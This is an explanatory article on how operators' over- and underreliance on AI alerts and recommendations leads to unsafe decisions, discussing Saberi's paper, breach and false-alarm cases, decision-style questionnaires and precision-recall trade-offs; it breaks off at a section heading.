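# Human-factor causes of unsafe AI-based decisions: mismatch between workers and the AI systems they operate

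## How can an accurate AI system still lead to an unsafe decision?

Organisations use AI systems to make decisions, or to help people make them, about which email to block, which patient to examine first or when to clear a mine. These systems take in data and return an output, such as a label, a score, a warning or a recommended action. In many workplaces, whether that output leads to harm depends on the operator, the person who decides what to do with it or supervises the system while it acts. People can be hurt if the operator ignores a correct warning or acts on a wrong one without checking it.

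Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, dealt with such failures in cockpits and control rooms long before today's AI systems. The subject is now a concern in AI safety too, because many more workers see an AI system's output when they make decisions.

### The terms

*Accuracy* is the share of cases in which a system's output is correct. *Robustness* is how well that accuracy holds up when conditions change, such as when the system meets dirty data, unfamiliar cases or someone trying to fool it. Developers can measure both before customers use the product. But accuracy is an average. A scam filter with 99% accuracy still gets one email in a hundred wrong, and the person reading that email can't tell from the accuracy figure that the filter has misjudged it.

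In *advisory mode*, which some authors call augmentation, the AI system recommends and the operator decides. In *automatic mode*, the system decides or acts, and the operator can at most supervise or override it. The same product can often run in either mode. Security software, for example, may report a suspicious file to an analyst and wait, or delete the file at once.

*Overreliance* means accepting AI advice that is wrong, and *underreliance* means rejecting AI advice that is right. Both terms describe results rather than attitudes, so an employee who has good reason to trust a filter still overrelies on it by trusting it on the day it fails. Judging whether an operator generally trusts AI too much or too little therefore requires looking at many decisions rather than a single incident.

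A little arithmetic shows how much the operator can change. Suppose a system gives the right yes-or-no answer in 95 cases out of 100. An operator who accepts every answer also ends up with 95 right decisions. A second operator rejects 10 of the 95 right answers and catches only one of the five wrong ones, and ends up with 86. A third keeps all 95 right answers and catches three of the wrong ones, which makes 98. The model is the same each time. In general, if *a* is the system's accuracy, *u* the share of its right answers that the operator rejects, and *o* the share of its wrong answers that the operator accepts, then the share of correct final decisions is

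*a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*).

Improving the model raises its accuracy, *a*, but may not raise *u*, the share of right answers the operator accepts, or *o*, the share of wrong answers the operator rejects. When the system is accurate, a change in *u* affects more decisions than an equal change in *o*. At 95% accuracy, rejecting one more percent of the right answers spoils nineteen times as many decisions as accepting one more percent of the wrong ones. This comparison only counts decisions, however, and accepting one wrong answer may do more harm than rejecting a hundred right ones.

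### Saberi's argument

In *The Human Factor in AI Safety*, Saberi (2022) bases an argument about AI safety on this dependence. Saberi divides a product's life into two stages. In development, a supplier builds and tests the system, usually (Saberi assumes) outside the company that will use it. In deployment, the company's own staff work with it. Saberi argues that AI safety researchers have concentrated on development, so their safeguards are only half of a solution.

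A supplier ships one product, but its users range from top managers to customers. They differ in experience and expertise, and some have no technical background. Some doubt that AI works, while others think it can solve everything. Saberi sorts them into skeptics, interactors and delegators, a typology from a 2021 study of executives by Philip Meissner and Christoph Keding.

Even the safest model can contribute to an accident if workers keep ignoring its recommendations. If they trust it blindly, they carry out its recommendations without first deciding whether to approve them, as they were supposed to. Saberi holds that people matter in automatic mode too, since much depends on whether somebody has the authority to override the system and would use it.

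Saberi concludes that an organisation should align its workers with the AI system before deployment. Otherwise, it should expect failures, especially in high-stakes work, "even with a robust and accurate AI-based system due to the misalignment". Saberi uses "misalignment" to mean a poor fit between how a worker makes decisions and how the system works, which can exist even when the system does exactly what its designers wanted. "Mismatch" is a less confusing word for this, because most writing on AI safety uses "misalignment" to mean that an AI system pursues goals its designers did not intend.

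The argument relies largely on two invented examples. John is an experienced engineer at a mining company that has recently introduced an AI-based alert system for evacuations. He believes most of the alerts are false and keeps ignoring them, and some miners are eventually injured. Jess, a new graduate who is a fan of AI and has a general understanding of it, has just joined an insurance company that uses a customised AI system to filter scam emails. She follows the system blindly and falls for a phishing attack (a message that tricks the reader into giving something away). The company leaks financial data, and Jess has to find another employer.

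John ignores a system that was right when it mattered, whereas Jess trusts a filter that missed a scam. Her example involves an accurate system only in the sense that accurate systems also make mistakes, and a worker who never checks for mistakes will accept all of them.

Saberi does not give the share of alerts that were false, so John may have been right about it. Suppose that real danger arises on one shift in a thousand, and that the system sounds the alarm on 99% of dangerous shifts and 1% of safe ones. Over 100,000 shifts, it would give 99 correct alarms on the 100 dangerous shifts and 999 false alarms on the 99,900 safe ones. The system would be right on 99% of shifts, but only about one alarm in eleven would be genuine. An engineer who said that most of the alerts were false would be correct. He would still be wrong to ignore them if an unnecessary evacuation wastes a few hours and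 a missed one kills people. But his mistake would be in how he weighs the consequences, and telling him that the system is 99% accurate would not correct it.

*The Human Factor in AI Safety* is a conceptual paper and reports no data. Saberi promises real-world scenarios in the abstract but calls John and Jess "toy examples", and the paper contains no experiment, survey or record of an actual accident. Saberi also claims that safety researchers neglect deployment, but gives no count of the literature. The arithmetic above is enough to show that the outcome depends on the user as well as the model. The lack of data matters more for the advice to match workers and systems before deployment, which could be false. That advice rests on Saberi's untested assumptions that people differ in ways stable enough for an employer to detect in advance, and that acting on those differences prevents accidents.

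### Correct alerts that nobody acted on

The theft of customer data from the American retailer Target in late 2013 closely resembles John's case. Attackers used a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor to enter the company's network, then put malicious software on the tills that copied card data as customers paid. They took the details of some 40 million payment cards and personal information on up to 70 million customers. The Senate Commerce Committee's majority staff compiled an official account, *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), from press reports and expert analyses before Target had finished its own forensic investigation.

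On 30 November the attackers installed a program to move the stolen data through and out of the network, and they updated it twice around midnight on 2 December. Each installation set off an urgent alert in a detection system from the security firm FireEye. Symantec antivirus software had already detected malicious behaviour on the same server around 28 November. The data began to leave on 2 December. Target's security team did not react to the alerts, and company officials later told Congress that they did not know of the breach until the Department of Justice contacted them on 12 December.

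FireEye's product could also delete malicious software automatically, but Target's team had turned that function off. Target was therefore running the system in advisory mode, where an alert has no effect until somebody acts on it.

The system was accurate on these alerts. The malicious software was real, and FireEye's product had reportedly even identified the servers the stolen data was going to. Its general record is less clear. The alert had the generic name "malware.binary", and the Senate Commerce Committee staff thought Target's analysts might have taken it for a false alarm if the system went off often. The blog post *Target ignored its own warning system* (2014) quotes a Reuters story in which experts said that the vast majority of FireEye's customers turn automatic deletion off, because it is known for flagging harmless data and can stop email and web traffic. The same post describes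 a breach at another retailer, Neiman Marcus, where staff let almost 60,000 alarms pass because they thought them false. Target's analysts may therefore have had the same kind of reason as John for not reacting. The case shows people failing to act on a correct automated warning, but the Senate staff never called the detector AI, so it is evidence about AI only to the extent that operators treat AI and other automated warnings alike.

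In March 2023 an employee of Capita, a British company that runs pension schemes and other services for hundreds of organisations, unintentionally downloaded a malicious file. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, investigated and reported in *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025) that a high-priority alert followed within ten minutes. Capita's target was to respond within one hour, but it took 58 hours to quarantine the device. By then the attacker was able to exploit the company's systems, and went on to steal the personal information of 6.6 million people. Capita admitted liability.

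The alert was correct here as well, though the regulator does not describe the alerting tool as AI either. The delay had a different cause from the one in John's case. The ICO found that Capita's security centre was understaffed and had fallen well below its response targets for at least six months. Inside Privacy's *ICO Fines Capita £14 Million Over 2023 Data Breach* adds, citing the penalty notice, that the centre is understood to have had one analyst on each shift. An analyst working alone could believe every alert and still get to the important one two days late. Replacing that analyst would have changed very little, though someone who saw only a correct alert and a late response might blame the worker's skepticism.

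### A false alert that reached the police

At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, an AI system raised a false alarm on the evening of 20 October 2025. The county's schools use Omnilert, which searches security camera images for guns. It flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student who had an empty bag of chips. Armed police made him kneel, handcuffed him and searched him, Tsui and Sottile reported for CNN in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*.

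The school system had not meant to leave such a decision to the software. Under its procedure, trained staff in a central safety office review every alert, then either cancel it or validate it and notify the police. Principals also receive the alerts, but only for their information. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and the reviewers had cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours. The first police officer arrived at 7:23.

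The state's Inspector General for Education investigated how this could happen, and The Baltimore Banner quotes the findings. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Anyone zooming in on a phone screen could easily overlook the second text, which contained the cancellation. The principal noticed it only after the police had cleared the school grounds. The school system said it had trained principals in person before activating Omnilert, but the investigators could not confirm this because nobody produced attendance records.

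Omnilert was wrong about Allen. The company blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image, while the Inspector General attributed the alert to the position and movement of his hand. School officials nevertheless said that the system had worked as intended. In a sense it had, because the procedure assumes that many alerts will be mistaken and that people will weed them out. Staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. A principal who knew this would have had strong grounds for doubting any single alert. The figure is not an error rate, though, because some of the other alerts may have shown real but harmless objects.

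Kenwood counts as overreliance by the definition, because the principal passed on a false alert as a threat eleven minutes after colleagues had dismissed it. Unlike Jess, however, the principal did not trust the alert blindly. The principal studied the image on a small screen and tried to reach the safety staff, but missed the one message that would have settled the question.

*Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* (CBS News, 2026) reports that current and former students sued the school district, the police department and the company behind the system in November 2026. Their complaint alleges that school officials used the technology "with no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (quoted in Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*). The official timeline is evidence against the claim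 that there were no protocols at all, because one existed and the reviewers followed it within two minutes. However, the protocol did not stop a person outside the review from calling the police.

Cases closer to Jess's have come from facial recognition, where software compares a face in a picture with a collection of photographs and proposes a match. Alain Vizcay Osorio was jailed after his arrest for check fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. He accuses a detective in Florence, Kentucky, of relying on a match alone, although the department's policy, according to the complaint, treats a match only as a lead to investigate. No court has yet established whether the detective did so. But a federal judge let the suit go ahead in November 2026 and held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated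 conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

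## What is a decision style, and how well does it predict the use of AI advice?

Saberi's advice to match workers with AI systems before deployment is useful only if an employer can predict who will ignore alerts, as the engineer John did, and who will follow an AI system blindly, as Jess did with the email filter. The three user types that Saberi borrows from Meissner and Keding are based on one possible predictor, the worker's *decision style*, or habitual way of approaching decisions. Some people collect all the facts they can before they choose, others follow a hunch, and others put the choice off or leave it to somebody else.

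Most people do all of these things now and then, but someone with a particular decision style leans the same way in very different decisions, so how they chose a house helps to predict how they will respond to a security alert. A style differs from a skill, because a methodical person can still decide badly. It also differs from an opinion about AI, because someone who leaves every decision to a colleague may still dislike computers.

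### The two main questionnaires

Researchers usually measure decision style by asking people to describe themselves. In Scott and Bruce's General Decision Making Style inventory, published in 1995, people rate their agreement with 25 statements on a scale from 1 to 5. According to *General Decision Making Style (GDMS)*, an overview from the University of British Columbia's Sauder School of Business, the answers yield separate scores for five styles, so a manager can score high on both the rational and the intuitive scale.

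Leon Mann and colleagues published the Melbourne Decision Making Questionnaire in 1997. It grew out of a theory Mann developed with Irving Janis, which holds that hard choices cause stress and that people cope with it in different ways. Some search carefully for information, while others get somebody else to choose. Respondents mark each of the questionnaire's statements as true, sometimes true or not true for them.

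| Questionnaire | Style | What a high scorer tends to do | Sample statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Decision Making Style | Rational | Search thoroughly and compare options logically | "I make decisions in a logical and systematic way." |
| | Intuitive | Rely on hunches and feelings | "When I make decisions, I tend to rely on my intuition." |
| | Spontaneous | Decide as fast as possible | "I generally make snap decisions." |
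| | Dependent | Look for advice and direction | "I rarely make important decisions without consulting other people." |
| | Avoidant | Postpone or avoid deciding | "I avoid making important decisions until the pressure is on." |
| Melbourne | Vigilance | Gather and weigh information before choosing | "I like to consider all of the alternatives." |
| | Hypervigilance | Decide in a hurried, anxious way | "I feel as if I am under tremendous time pressure when making decisions." |
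| | Buckpassing | Leave the decision to someone else | "I prefer to leave decisions to others." |
| | Procrastination | Put the decision off | "I waste a lot of time on trivial matters …" |

The dependent style and buckpassing look alike, but they could lead to different uses of AI. Managers with either style would open an AI system's recommendation. A dependent manager wants advice and may still weigh it. Only buckpassers have a reason to stop thinking once the recommendation appears, because they want to be rid of the decision.

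A questionnaire is *reliable* if it measures something consistently, and *valid* if it measures what it is meant to measure. Reliability is usually reported as Cronbach's alpha, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises when each person answers the statements within a scale in a similar way. Researchers generally accept values above 0.7. In *Passing the Buck to AI*, Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025) gave three of the four Melbourne scales to 810 people and obtained 0.81 for buckpassing and 0.74 for both vigilance and hypervigilance. An earlier cross-cultural study by Mann and colleagues had found similar values. UBC Sauder's overview lists several validation studies of the General Decision Making Style inventory but gives no reliability figures.

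An acceptable alpha shows that the statements in a scale belong together. It does not show whether the same person would get the same score a year later or on a bad day, which an employer needs to know. Mei and colleagues distinguish the Melbourne patterns from stable personality traits, because the patterns are ways of coping with stress and can change with the situation. Janis and Mann thought that everyone can use all four patterns but favours one. The scales also overlap, as people who scored high on buckpassing tended to score high on hypervigilance too (correlation 0.59). The average vigilance score was 9.4 out of 12, so most people describe themselves as careful, and the scale leaves little room for higher scores.

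The evidence that decision-style scales are valid is modest. UBC Sauder reports that in work by Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2007), people with a more rational style did better on a test of decision-making competence (a correlation of 0.22). People with a more spontaneous style did worse on the test (−0.29) and had worse decision outcomes in life (−0.33). Squaring these correlations shows that each pair of measures shares between 5% and 11% of its variation. In a study of military officers, those with a more avoidant style had more of the stress hormone cortisol in their saliva around an exam. This suggests that the scale measures more than how people like to describe themselves, although the significance levels imply that the study had fewer than thirty officers.

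So we can learn something from the scores about how people decide in general, but not necessarily about how they treat a recommendation from an AI system.

### Where the skeptic, the interactor and the delegator come from

Meissner and Keding presented their three types in *The Human Factor in AI-Based Decision-Making* (MIT Sloan Management Review, October 2021). They gave 140 senior executives in the United States the same strategic decision, whether to invest in a new technology that might open up business opportunities. They told every executive that an AI system for evaluating such opportunities had recommended the investment. The executives then stated how likely they were to invest, how much money they would commit and how much input they wanted from AI.

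Meissner and Keding sorted the executives into four decision styles, using the Scott and Bruce inventory but merging the intuitive and spontaneous styles. Given identical advice, executives with some styles invested up to 18% more on average than those with others.

Meissner and Keding then derived three types from how the executives reacted to the AI's recommendation. Rational executives seemed reluctant to give up autonomy. Avoidant executives, who normally postpone decisions, were happy to let the AI decide. The rest welcomed the recommendation but were also confident of choosing without it. The corresponding types are the skeptic, who does not follow the AI and wants to understand every detail first, the delegator, who largely transfers the decision to the AI, and the interactor, who treats it as one tool among many.

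This is a reasonable way to generate a hypothesis but a weak basis for sorting staff. The article does not report how many executives belonged to each type, which styles were 18% apart or how likely such a gap was to arise by chance. It gives no score above which a person counts as a delegator. The reasoning may also be circular. If "skeptic" means someone who does not follow the AI, then calling John a skeptic describes what he did with the alerts but does not explain it. The type could predict his behavior only if a questionnaire he filled in beforehand could identify him as a skeptic.

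A more serious problem is that the investment case had no correct answer. CIO Dive, a trade publication that interviewed both researchers, describes it as hypothetical, so there was no later profit or loss to compare the choices with. An executive who refused to invest may have rejected good advice or avoided a bad deal. Overreliance and underreliance cannot be calculated from such a case because both depend on whether the advice was right. The study shows that executives differ in how willing they are to follow an AI recommendation, but not that skeptics or delegators make more mistakes.

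The differences may not even have to do with AI. The system only ever recommended investing, and the article describes no group that faced the decision without AI or with a recommendation against it, so executives who like to invest would look like people who like to follow AI. Keding lent some support to this reading in an account published by ESCP Business School, where both authors worked. He observed that people "show the same behavioural patterns whether or not AI is involved". If he is right, employers might be able to use a general questionnaire about decisions for AI systems without modifying it, but the 18% would measure a general difference in appetite for investment rather than in how people use AI.

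Meissner and Keding suggest that skeptics suffer from an illusion of control and that delegators use the AI as a personal insurance policy in case something goes wrong, but these motives go beyond what they asked the executives. An online experiment by Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch, reported in *Managerial advice-taking*, makes the insurance motive plausible. They studied why managers take advice from people and from machines, and concluded that the wish to share responsibility outweighs the wish to be accurate. Their conclusion also covers human advisors, so managers who use an algorithm to share responsibility might otherwise use a consultant for the same purpose.

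Another experiment by the same two researchers gives a rather different picture of executives. In *Managerial overreliance on AI-augmented decision-making processes* (Keding and Meissner, 2021), 150 senior executives read a short scenario about an investment in research and development. This time the researchers compared advice from an AI system with advice from a human. Executives trusted the AI more, were more inclined to act on its advice and rated the resulting decision more highly, partly because they saw a process that included AI as more structured.

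The two findings are compatible, because executives can differ widely and still prefer AI advice on average. The comparison with human advice suggests that the main problem in the boardroom is too much trust, whereas an employer who had read only about the three types might expect it to be skepticism. Keding and Meissner call their finding overreliance. As the term is used here, it would apply only if the AI's advice was wrong, and they measured how good the executives thought the decision was, not its actual quality.

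### A test with right and wrong answers

The 2025 experiment by Mei and colleagues used questions with known answers, which the investment case lacked; that was its main weakness. They recruited volunteers between August 2023 and April 2024 through LabintheWild, a website where people take part in studies to learn about themselves. The advertisement asked "What is your decision-making style?". After exclusions, 810 people aged 12 to 90 from 69 countries remained.

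Each participant imagined that a manager wanted a nutrition pamphlet for an organisation concerned with children's health, and had to decide whether ten statements about food were facts or myths. One of the myths was that pregnant women should eat for two. Participants could answer at once or first click to see ChatGPT's verdict, then click again for a short explanation. Mei and colleagues had prepared the answers in advance, so everyone who opened the verdict on a given statement saw the same one. For each person, four of the ten verdicts were wrong. The instructions included a warning that the AI might not always be accurate.

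The researchers tested nine hypotheses, three each for vigilance, hypervigilance and buckpassing, and the data supported four. Hypervigilance predicted nothing. More vigilant people were no more likely to open the AI's verdict, but those who opened the explanation spent longer on it, by about half a second for each point on the vigilance scale. The average time was 14 seconds, and the full 12-point range would correspond to a difference of about six seconds.

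The other three supported hypotheses concerned buckpassing. Participants who scored more than one standard deviation above the average on buckpassing opened the AI's verdict on 33% of statements, while those more than one standard deviation below it did so on 25%. High scorers also spent slightly less time on the explanations, and 20% of them reported relying on the AI most or all of the time, compared with 12% of low scorers.

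An eight-point difference amounts to less than one extra click in ten statements. When Mei and colleagues controlled for age, education, knowledge of nutrition and opinion of AI, the estimated effect of buckpassing fell by about a quarter and no longer met the usual standard of significance (p = 0.06). In the same analysis, describing one's knowledge of nutrition as average instead of above average had a larger effect on opening the verdict than moving from the bottom of the buckpassing scale to the top. Mei and colleagues point out that buckpassing is related to age and education, so these controls may remove some of its genuine effect.

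Accuracy hardly depended on decision style. High buckpassers got 68% of the statements right and low buckpassers 71%. On the statements where the AI was wrong, the figures were 45% and 49%. Neither difference was significant. Mei and colleagues write in their introduction that buckpassers are more susceptible to misinformation from AI. The data instead support the more careful statement in their limitations section, that they cannot draw firm conclusions about how buckpassing affects performance.

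Opening the verdict, by contrast, went with a large difference in accuracy. When the AI was wrong, people who had opened its verdict answered correctly 23% of the time, and people who had not, 57%. When it was right, the figures were 90% and 84%. Some of this gap must come from people consulting the AI when they were unsure, since they would have done worse on those statements anyway. But suppose that all of it came from reading the verdict. With six right verdicts and four wrong ones, opening one would then change accuracy on average by

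0.6 × (+6) + 0.4 × (−34) = −10 percentage points.

High buckpassers opened about 8 more verdicts per 100 statements than low buckpassers did. Even on the generous assumption that opening a verdict lowers the chance of a correct answer by ten percentage points, the extra verdicts would lead to only about 0.8 fewer correct answers per 100 statements.

Whether consulting the AI helps or hurts also depends on the system's accuracy. ChatGPT originally judged 27 of the 30 statements correctly, but Mei and colleagues reversed six of its answers to produce enough errors to study. Had participants seen its real answers, the same calculation would give a gain of two points per opened verdict, and the buckpassers' extra clicks would have helped them slightly. The break-even point is an accuracy of 85%. A worker's tendency to consult the AI is therefore not in itself a defect, and a score for that tendency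 does not measure risk.

### How much of the difference style explains

Mei and colleagues also report how well their statistical model fits, and the two figures they give are easy to misread. The model predicts the *odds* that a person opens the AI's verdict on a statement, which is the chance of opening it divided by the chance of not opening it. The logarithm of the odds is a sum:

log odds = constant + (effects of the three style scores) + *p* + *s*.

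Here *p* adjusts for the individual person, who may click more or less than others with the same scores, and *s* adjusts for the statement, because more people consult the AI about some statements than about others. For example, few people need help judging "Water is essential to the normal function of all organs", but more may want help judging whether a diet should suit one's blood group.

Let *F* be the variance that comes from the style scores, *P* the variance between persons that the scores leave unexplained, *S* the variance between statements, and *E* the remaining randomness in each click. By the usual definitions, the model's two measures of fit are

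marginal *R*² = *F* / (*F* + *P* + *S* + *E*)

conditional *R*² = (*F* + *P* + *S*) / (*F* + *P* + *S* + *E*).

Mei and colleagues found that the three style scores together explained 0.6% of the variance in whether a person opened the AI's verdict on a given statement (marginal R² = 0.006). Adding the differences between persons and between statements raised the total to 47% (conditional R² = 0.470).

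The second figure, 47%, combines *P* and *S*, which Mei and colleagues do not report separately. In principle, most of it could come from some statements being harder than others, so it does not show that people differ enormously or that the questionnaire misses nearly all of the difference between them.

Participants did seem to differ a good deal, though. The share of verdicts that a person opened ranged from none to all, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points. If everybody had had the same 30% chance of opening each verdict, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of only about 14 points over ten statements. Something about the participants made some of them open far more verdicts than others, at least during the nine-minute study. Their Melbourne scores explain very little of this variation. Age, education, self-rated knowledge and opinion of AI explain more, but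 together with the Melbourne scores they still account for only 3.3% of it.

The study used only one task, mistakes had mild consequences, and ChatGPT had written the answers in 2023. The participants wanted to find out their decision style and may have been more reflective than most people. None of them was under much pressure, and style could matter more for people who are, since the questionnaire that measures it is about coping with stress.

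### Need for cognition, attitudes and confidence

Decision style is only one personal quality that might predict how someone uses AI. Researchers have paid at least as much attention to *need for cognition*, the tendency to seek out and enjoy hard thinking. People who disagree with the statement "Thinking is not my idea of fun" score high on it. Researchers expect these people to check an AI system's answer because they enjoy checking things.

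The largest supporting study is Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), they ran three experiments with more than 1,300 people and nearly 10,000 trials. Participants solved reasoning problems and could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had set up to be right on some problems and wrong on others. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that people working alone were right about 46% of the time, compared with 71% when the AI was correct and roughly 31% when it was faulty. People with a high need for cognition or higher fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) rejected the wrong answers more often. People who trusted AI more followed it more, including when it was wrong.

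Employers would want this kind of evidence because it links a trait to errors, but other recent studies do not fully agree with it. In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025) gave 50 computing students 14 programming problems and a chatbot whose first recommendation was sound on eight problems and deliberately flawed on six. Students with a higher need for cognition were less likely to reject good recommendations (a correlation of −0.31). But none of the six qualities measured beforehand, including need for cognition and general trust in AI, was significantly related to accepting the flawed ones.

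With only 50 students, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a weak link to overreliance. The need-for-cognition scale was also unusual because it measured enjoyment of thinking about programming, and people who enjoy that are often good at it. The students' programming knowledge predicted underreliance more strongly (−0.44) than their need for cognition did. In a workplace, too, a score that seems to measure a thoughtful temperament may partly measure how well the person knows the job.

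Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, studied whether people turn to AI in the first place. They gave 498 American adults four short tasks each, such as adding two numbers or writing a thank-you note, with a chatbot available beside the answer box. About a fifth never used it, and 17.5% used it every time. A more favourable attitude to AI predicted who did so, but need for cognition did not (p = 0.50).

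The attitude result deserves some caution because one of the four statements on the scale, "I think I will use AI technology in the future", comes close to asking about the behaviour the scale is meant to predict. Participants also filled in the scale after the tasks, when they already knew whether they had used the chatbot. In a separate sample, Yu and colleagues found that people who dislike thinking expected help to save them more time. This held whether the help came from an AI or another person, so it too may be true of people in general and not specific to AI.

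Short questionnaires can measure these qualities consistently. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), a three-item scale for need for cognition reached an alpha of 0.88 among 455 people, and a four-item scale for attitudes to AI reached 0.93. However, people's attitudes to AI do not always predict how they use its advice. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a study in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it carried an AI label, although the label changed neither their accuracy nor their reliance on the advice.

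Trust can be a result of relying on AI as well as a cause. Pitts and colleagues found that students' general trust before the task did not predict overreliance, but their trust in the chatbot afterwards was clearly related to it (0.44). Students who had accepted bad code without noticing had no reason to distrust the chatbot.

In these studies, confidence about the task at hand predicted the use of AI advice better than any trait did. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, had 200 people plan four events, such as a camping trip and an office recruitment day. Before each one, participants rated their confidence in their own planning and in the AI's. They could then write a plan unaided or ask for the AI's suggestions, and they asked for suggestions for 81% of the events.

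An increase of one standard deviation in confidence in the AI multiplied the odds of asking for advice by about five, and an equal increase in self-confidence divided them by about five. In the experiment by Mei and colleagues, an increase of one standard deviation in buckpassing multiplied the odds of opening the AI's verdict by only 1.2. The comparison is rough because the tasks were different, but the gap is large. Participants who trusted the AI more for the event at hand also copied more of its text, but their general opinions about AI, given at the end of the study, were largely unrelated to how much they copied.

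However, neither people's confidence in themselves nor their confidence in the AI detectably predicted whether they would notice a mistake. Colombatto and colleagues had removed an important step from each of the AI's plans. People who wrote their plan without advice included that step 30% of the time, compared with only 15% for people who asked for advice. So few people included the step that a small effect of confidence would have been hard to find.

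These studies disagree partly because they measure different things, such as whether people consult an AI system, follow its recommendations, or notice its errors. A trait that predicts one of these may not predict the others. Attitudes and confidence seem to have most to do with whether people consult the system. Need for cognition may have more to do with whether they catch its errors, but the evidence for this comes mainly from Shaw and Nave, and the much smaller study by Pitts and colleagues did not find it.

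### What a score can tell an employer

Melbourne scores would help a company only slightly in predicting which of its staff will rely on a new AI system. In the data from Mei and colleagues, high buckpassers opened the AI's verdict more often than low buckpassers by an average of 8 percentage points, but individual rates had a standard deviation of 26 points. If the rates followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen high buckpasser would open the verdict more often than a randomly chosen low one about 59 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. Two-thirds of the participants scored between these two groups, where the questionnaire is even less useful for prediction.

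An employer using the questionnaire would probably predict less accurately. The volunteers on LabintheWild wanted an honest description of themselves and had nothing to gain from a false one, whereas a job applicant who reads "I do not like to take responsibility for making decisions" knows which answer the company prefers. There are signs of this bias even where no job is at stake. In a study of military officers that UBC Sauder summarises, those who tended to present themselves favourably also described themselves as more rational, less avoidant and less spontaneous. These correlations were small, between 0.15 and 0.20, but the effects the employer hopes to find are also small.

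Selecting people by their scores would also partly select them by age. Average buckpassing was 5.6 out of 12 among participants under 18 and 3.0 among those aged 45 to 54. Mann and colleagues had earlier found higher scores in East Asian countries such as Japan than in Western ones. A company that screened out buckpassers would turn away more young people and possibly more people from some cultures, even though the scores barely predict who makes mistakes with AI.

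The scores are somewhat useful for groups. A company that finds a lot of buckpassing in one department has a weak reason to suspect that people there won't read long explanations from its AI system, and could check whether this happens. Researchers can use the scales to test whether a new design helps some people more than others. A manager who fills one in may also learn something about their own habits. Meissner and Keding similarly advised companies to make executives aware of their tendencies.

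A style questionnaire would leave out John's distrust of this particular system and Jess's faith in AI. Saberi describes these attitudes but does not say whether John makes snap decisions or consults his colleagues. The recent studies suggest that people's beliefs about a particular system, and about their own ability at a particular task, predict their use of AI advice better than their general style does. But an employer cannot learn these beliefs from a form that applicants complete before they have seen the system, and the beliefs change as people gain experience with it. Knowing them also would not show whether Jess can recognise a scam that the filter has missed. To find that out, the company would have to test her with emails it already knows to be scams or legitimate.

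## How does one AI system produce different errors with different operators?

An insurance company that has collected scams and genuine emails to test Jess can also use them to test its filter. Saberi imagines the company receiving 260 emails in a day, 60 of them scams, and choosing between two AI models that flag suspicious emails. The counts in this table are illustrative.

| | Model A | Model B |
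|---|---|---|
| Scams flagged (true positives) | 40 | 58 |
| Scams let through (false negatives) | 20 | 2 |
| Genuine emails flagged (false positives) | 2 | 30 |
| Genuine emails let through (true negatives) | 198 | 170 |

Specialists call this kind of table a *confusion matrix*. *Precision* is the share of a system's flags that are right, and *recall*, or sensitivity, is the share of the items it should flag that it actually flags. Model A has a precision of 95% (40 of 42 flags) and a recall of 67% (40 of 60 scams). Model B has a precision of 66% (58 of 88) and a recall of 97% (58 of 60). Model A is more accurate overall, as 91.5% of its verdicts are right, compared with 87.7% of Model B's.

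Model B is probably the better choice for Jess, even though Model A is more accurate. She is a delegator who believes every verdict, so 20 scams get past her with Model A and two with Model B. She also discards two genuine emails with Model A and 30 with Model B. If a successful scam does *c* times as much harm as a lost email, the day's errors do as much harm as 20*c* + 2 lost emails with Model A and 2*c* + 30 with Model B. Model B therefore does less harm if *c* exceeds about 1.6, and *c* is probably in the hundreds for an insurer that holds its customers' financial data.

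*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) studies operators who either accept an AI's recommendation or solve the task themselves. The researchers trained models to maximise the value of the team's decisions, accounting for the effort of checking and the harm from mistakes. On several real datasets, the most accurate model did not always lead to the most valuable team decisions.

### When the system picks out safe items

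Saberi's next example reverses the preference. Elizabeth trusts YouTube's film recommendations and sometimes leaves her nine-year-old daughter Emma alone with a film while she checks her email. The AI system has to pick out the 60 films suitable for children from 260 free ones.

With the same counts as before, Model A recommends 42 films, of which two are unsuitable, and Model B recommends 88, of which 30 are unsuitable. If Emma watches ten recommended films at random, she will see about three unsuitable ones with Model B and most likely none or one with Model A. Model A misses 20 suitable films, but that does her no harm. Saberi concludes that a delegator needs high recall from a system that picks out dangerous items and high precision from one that picks out safe items.

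In both cases, a delegator is harmed when the system treats something unsafe as safe. The scam filter in effect labels every unflagged email safe. Model A leaves 218 emails unflagged, and 9% of them are scams, compared with 1% of the 172 that Model B leaves unflagged. Elizabeth and Jess both need a system whose "safe" labels are almost always right.

Saberi presents the choice of metric as depending on the user's type, but the examples don't quite show this. Both users are delegators, and the examples differ in the kind of item the system picks out. An interactor who opened every flagged email and recognised the genuine ones would also be safer with Model B. She would recover the 30 genuine emails and still miss only two scams, though she would have 88 emails to check instead of 42.

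### Saberi's table of consequences

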